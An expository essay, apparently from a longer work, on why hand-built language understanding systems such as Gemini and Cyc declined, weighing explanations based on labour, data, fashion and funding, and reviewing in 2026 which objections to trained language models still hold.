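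### Gemini

The builders of Gemini, a hand-built parser for spoken requests about air travel, measured how much of their data it covered at each stage. Dowding, Gawron and colleagues (1994), in *Gemini*, describe a lexicon of 1,315 base entries, which rules for word forms expanded to 2,019. The main grammar had 243 rules for structure and 315 for meaning. The team developed the system on 5,875 requests and then ran it once on 756 new ones. These are the percentages of requests that passed each stage:

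| Stage | Development requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Every word is in the lexicon | 99.1 | 95.9 |
| The grammar finds a structure | 94.2 | 90.9 |
| The structure has an acceptable meaning | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| The same, after correcting slips of speech | 89.1 | 86.0 |

The share of requests with unknown words rose 3.2 points, from 0.9 to 4.1 percent, while grammatical coverage fell 3.3 points. Missing vocabulary therefore probably explains nearly all of the loss, and the grammar carried over to new requests very well. A small gap in the lexicon was enough to cause this loss. If the requests averaged eight words, Gemini went from lacking about one word in 900 to one in 190.

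The figures for the development requests are more discouraging, because the team could see these requests and keep adding rules, yet one in eight still had no acceptable meaning. Presumably many of the remaining requests each needed their own rule, or a rule that would have caused problems elsewhere.

### When new entries do harm

Adding an entry can make a parser worse at sentences it already handled. If each of eight words in a sentence has two entries, there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to choose among them. A third entry for each word raises this to 6,561. The grammar rules out most combinations, but the parser has to choose among the rest.

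In a made-up example, a parser analyses 80 of 100 sentences and gets 76 right, so its precision is 95 percent and its recall is 76 percent. Its builder adds entries that let it analyse ten more sentences, eight of them correctly. The new entries also add wrong readings to the original 80 sentences, and the parser now chooses a wrong reading for four that it used to get right. It gets 80 of 90 sentences right, so recall rises to 80 percent and precision falls to 89 percent. If the new entries had made it get nine of the original sentences wrong instead of four, recall would have fallen too.

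Dowding and colleagues described this tension and tried to limit it. Speakers correct themselves, as in "from San Francisco no from Pittsburgh", or repeat a word, as in "June June tenth". Gemini could look for such patterns and delete the first version. Deleting words is risky, so the program did this only when it found no acceptable meaning for the whole request. The new requests included 26 of these slips. Gemini found 11 and analysed eight of them correctly. It also "corrected" two requests that contained no slip. All these requests would otherwise have failed, so the mistakes did not reduce coverage, but they could replace a missing answer with a wrong one.

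Restrictions on meaning remove many absurd readings, but they also reject any sensible use of a word that the developers had not thought of. In Gemini, for example, the object of "depart" had to be an airport or a city.

### Cyc

Air travel is a narrow subject. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is the most determined attempt to write down broad knowledge by hand. It aimed to record common sense, which writers leave out because every reader knows it. For example, Lenat (1995) notes that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, although half a table is not a table.

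Readers use much of this knowledge to understand sentences. Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc's staff looked through random texts for places where the writer relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. One example is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". The reader knows that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns don't. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn.

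A staff member would then generalize the fact as far as possible, perhaps to "animals have heads", and write it in Cyc's logical language. They would also add related facts, such as that an animal has only one head and keeps the same one all its life. Almost all of these rules hold only by default, because there are exceptions such as two-headed calves and mythical hydras. A good generalization could save a lot of work. It would take on the order of a hundred million separate rules to record that a moose is not a mouse, and likewise for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Cyc's staff instead loaded the biological classification and added a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one group is part of the other.

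Cyc answers a question by chaining such rules together. Lenat and Marcus use the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step, and ask whether the person is smiling. One of the rules needed is

`∀x ∀y (person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) → loves(x, y))`

where ∀ means "for every" and → means "implies", so that people love their children. Other rules say that a daughter is a child, that a first step is an achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people smile. Together they support the answer "yes". Because each rule is only usually true, the result is a strong argument and falls short of a proof.

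By 2023 Cyc had tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Lenat and Marcus put the effort at 2,000 person-years over four decades. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) gives about 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million. Together, these figures work out to roughly $7 and eight minutes of work per assertion. That is fast for the careful procedure described above, so software tools must have done much of the work. For comparison, the ERG took more than thirty person-years.

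Nobody knew in advance how much common sense there was to write down. In 1986, Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice as much. The project took about 2,000 person-years and produced more than 25 million assertions, over 100 times his minimum, but Cyc still could not do what he had built it to do.

A program with millions of rules has to find the right ones as well as store them. Cyc's general method of reasoning was so slow that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The staff switched it off around 2013, and the only change they noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. Besides the rules, people had to write the more than 1,100 specialized reasoners that made Cyc usable, such as one for quadratic equations and one for questions about whether one thing is inside another.

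### Cyc's English and how the project ended

Templates made it fairly easy to turn logic into stiff but readable English, but turning English into logic was much harder. As far as outsiders can tell, Cyc tried simple methods first, such as spotting keywords and matching phrases like "the heart of" followed by a city's name, and attempted a full grammatical analysis last. Lenat and Marcus class language understanding as an "AI-hard" problem, meaning one that may require solving most of artificial intelligence.

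Liu recounts that Lenat's original plan was for Cyc to eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. But reading required understanding English, and understanding English well required much of the knowledge that Cyc was supposed to get from reading. The breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

Cyc found paying customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), it flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Uses like this show that Cyc's knowledge had some value, but a much smaller system could also have contained this rule.

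Lenat died in 2023. Liu judges that Cyc has failed, which is fair when measured against Lenat's own goal of a machine with general intelligence. But Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) say in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the project continues. They also complain that restricted access kept an open community from forming around it, and that OpenCyc, the free version, contained only a small fraction of the whole. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company "lukewarm" and suggests the same reason.

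Cyc is therefore an imperfect test of hand-built knowledge. It was expensive and did not reach its goal, but outsiders could not build on it or measure how well it worked. A broad, open project might have achieved more for the same money.

### The labour of writing rules

Mooney (2004), in *Learning Semantic Parsers*, gives the most common explanation for the decline. The systems of the 1970s needed tedious knowledge engineering for every application, and they were brittle. Some could interpret only three or four particular stories, though in considerable depth. Researchers grew disenchanted and turned to simpler tasks.

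Mooney dates this to the early and middle 1980s, several years before statistical methods took over. The builders of the first generation of hand-built systems had therefore largely stopped working on the problem before there were trained systems to compete with theirs.

Mark Steedman, a linguist who developed combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), gives a similar account of grammars. In *Some Important Problems in Natural Language Processing* (Steedman, 2010), he recalls that by the mid-1980s grammars had become too big to manage and "mainly consisted of exceptions". For instance, a rule that words like "the" and "every" come before their noun fails on "whisky galore". CCG moves such exceptions into the lexicon by giving "every" the category `NP/N` and "galore" the category `NP\N`. This keeps the grammar simple, but a person or a program still has to supply the entry for "galore".

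Researchers then discovered that deriving a large grammar from a treebank was easier than writing one, which Steedman calls "an unexpected bonus". A treebank is a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure people have marked. Steedman describes the marking as laborious, and the largest treebank in 2010 had about a million words.

McShane and colleagues, who defend hand-built systems, object that critics of knowledge engineering always mention its cost, but annotation also takes time and money. They also argue that annotators can mark only simple things reliably. Their example is "Our local pool was closed because the filter was broken". A reader understands "the filter" because pools have filters. Finding this pair of words in its data doesn't help a learning program interpret "I had a piece of cake for lunch but didn't like the icing", which depends on knowing that cakes can have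 icing.

Annotating data for Alexa and for Microsoft's dialogue programs took long hours. If total hours were all that mattered, Mooney's explanation would be weak for small domains like the robot contest, where training a system could take as long as writing one by hand.

Another advantage of annotation is that it is easy to divide among many people. Genie's developers, for instance, could use online workers who knew nothing about its programming language. Rule-writing is harder to divide, because the people who write rules have to know what the other rules are. When Cycorp experimented with larger teams, total productivity generally went down, because the work lost coherence and the chains of reporting grew longer.

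Annotated examples also outlast the systems they were collected for. Researchers trained several very different programs on MARCO's route directions and used the GeoQuery questions for decades. Hand-written knowledge is harder to reuse. Chaudhri and colleagues, who want more of it, admit that knowledge written in one formal language tends to stay locked into it.

The labour explanation works best for broad subjects and for projects that have to outlive a single method, and less well for a small system with a stable task. Wolfram|Alpha also survived with hundreds of people writing its knowledge, partly because many of its subjects, such as physical constants and national populations, already come in orderly tables.

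### Data and computation

A different explanation is that large amounts of data work better than careful theories. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) argue that problems like language understanding can't be solved with neat formulas like those of physics. They note that even an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages. They recommend building models from the large quantities of unlabelled, noisy text that people produce anyway.

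In 2010 this was still in doubt. Steedman observed that in most areas accuracy rose at best in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training data:

`accuracy = a + b × log(data)`

Here a and b are constants, so every doubling of the data brings the same gain. He estimated that speech recognition would need about a million hours of recordings to match people. Nobody was going to pay for a treebank of even ten million words, and learning from unlabelled text did not seem to work.

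His formula has the same shape as the growth of a lexicon under Zipf's law, where each doubling also adds a fixed amount. Both methods had diminishing returns, but they differed in the cost of the next doubling. Another 50,000 lexical entries cost as much per entry as the first 50,000, or more, since rare words are less familiar to the people who define them. Once the web existed, another billion words of ordinary text cost very little, provided that a program could learn something useful from unlabeled text.

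By the end of the decade, a neural parser had outscored the ERG, and nearly all of its lead came from ELMo, which had learned from unlabelled text. Failures on new combinations of familiar words, such as "jump twice", also fell sharply after general training on English. Halevy and colleagues were right about what would eventually succeed, although Steedman was right about the methods available in 2010.

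The explanation fits the last stage of the decline much better than the earlier ones. Researchers had moved to statistical methods by the 1990s, and the semantic parsers of the early 2010s were trained on small data sets. On GeoQuery, a short list of hand-written word meanings still raised the score, and MARCO, which its builders had tuned on the test data, still outperformed the trained systems on whole routes in 2015. The results available in 2005 did not show which approach was better, so anyone who chose training over hand-building then was relying on future data and computers.

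### Fashion, benchmarks and money

Kenneth Church, who had counted the readings of sentences about blocks and boxes in 1982, later helped lead the statistical revival. According to *Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021), the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics had very few statistical papers in 1990. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011), Church recalls that the revival's supporters wanted only "a seat at the table". The small workshop they started in 1993 grew into EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences.

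Church came to think that the revival had succeeded too well. He worried about what students would do once their predecessors had solved the easy problems, and wanted them to learn enough linguistics to be ready for a change of direction. He expected machine translation to use "richer and richer linguistic representations", but the field switched to neural networks, which mostly did without them. In *The Case for Empiricism (With and Without Statistics)* (Church, 2014), he predicted more cautiously that the next dominant trend would be something other than the current one. He was right, but the new trend relied even more heavily on data than the old one.

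His forecast about linguistics failed, but fashion may still have affected which systems people built. McShane and colleagues say that practically all interest and resources moved away from knowledge-based systems around the turn of the century. They also criticize the field for rewarding application scores. Developers kept whatever raised an application's score and dropped whatever lowered it, which improves the application without necessarily bringing anyone closer to a program that understands language.

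Steedman gives an example of an error that an average score can hide. When he used Google's translation system to turn English sentences into Arabic and back, "This is the company that the bank bought" became "This is the company that bought the bank". The standard treebank has only about 1,000 clauses of this kind, so a parser that learned to get them right would barely improve its overall score. But a system that confuses subject and object could answer "What do frogs eat?" with "Herons".

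A hand-written grammar is well suited to such cases, but they add little to its average score. The ERG, for example, was better than the neural parser at finding a verb with all its roles but had a lower overall score. MARCO's history supports the same conclusion. If the field had valued both approaches equally, somebody would probably have tested MARCO on new directions to find out whether its lead was real.

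Funding is a weaker part of this explanation. Cyc was funded for four decades, partly by the government, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for Gemini. Companies also had their own reasons to switch. Amazon trained models for Alexa even though it did not need to impress conference reviewers. If one former engineer's account of Siri's six-week rebuilds is accurate, the way Apple stored its phrases gave it a strong practical reason to look for an alternative.

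Data shortages held back trained parsers too. Mooney complained in 2004 that very few researchers were working on learning to produce logical forms, and said one of the main obstacles was the lack of large annotated collections. Deep semantic analysis of any kind had gone out of fashion, whether people wrote the rules or a program learned them.

### The defenders' objections in 2026

Several objections to trained systems are now out of date. McShane and colleagues argued in 2022 that machine learning manipulates words without reaching their meanings. If we judge understanding by whether a system responds with the right action, current language models succeed on a far wider range of requests than any hand-built system did. They can also explain why a broken filter closes a pool and what icing has to do with cake, although nobody annotated those connections. The argument about annotation assumed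 that a program could learn such facts only from labelled examples.

The same is true of many errors that critics collected. Lenat and Marcus report that ChatGPT told them Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. That was a 2023 model, and current models have no trouble with this question. In 2025 Chaudhri and colleagues still wrote that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic. But language models now do research mathematics, and they can use a calculator for long multiplication.

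Other objections have held up better. Cyc can list every step behind an answer and the source of each fact, so a person can find and change a faulty rule. A language model can write out its reasons, but these may not describe how it reached the answer. Chaudhri and colleagues mention income tax as a case where accuracy and transparency matter so much that written rules are preferable. They also cite a survey of AI researchers in which 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. The survey records opinions from before the models of late 2026.

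A visible chain of reasoning can reveal errors only in the steps it contains. A program that translates a question into the wrong logical form can correctly prove the answer to a different question, and Cyc's builders found translation from English the hardest part. Language models are now much better at this, so Lenat and Marcus suggested combining them with logical systems so that each could check the other. A logical system could flag a language model's claim that no argument supports, and people could be suspicious of a logical conclusion that has no parallel in human writing.

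Chaudhri and colleagues want an open collection of checked knowledge that a programmer could install as easily as a software library. They note that each robotics project still builds its everyday knowledge separately. Language models could draft much of such a collection, as OntoAgent's developers propose for their lexicon. That would remove much of the work Mooney described, though people would still have to check the drafts.

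Hand-built parsers also had one feature worth keeping, which is that they stopped at unknown words, as SHRDLU did at "steeple". A language model almost always produces an output, so its coverage is close to 100 percent, but it can give a confident wrong answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Developers can let a model decline or ask a question, but they then have to test whether it does so at the right times.
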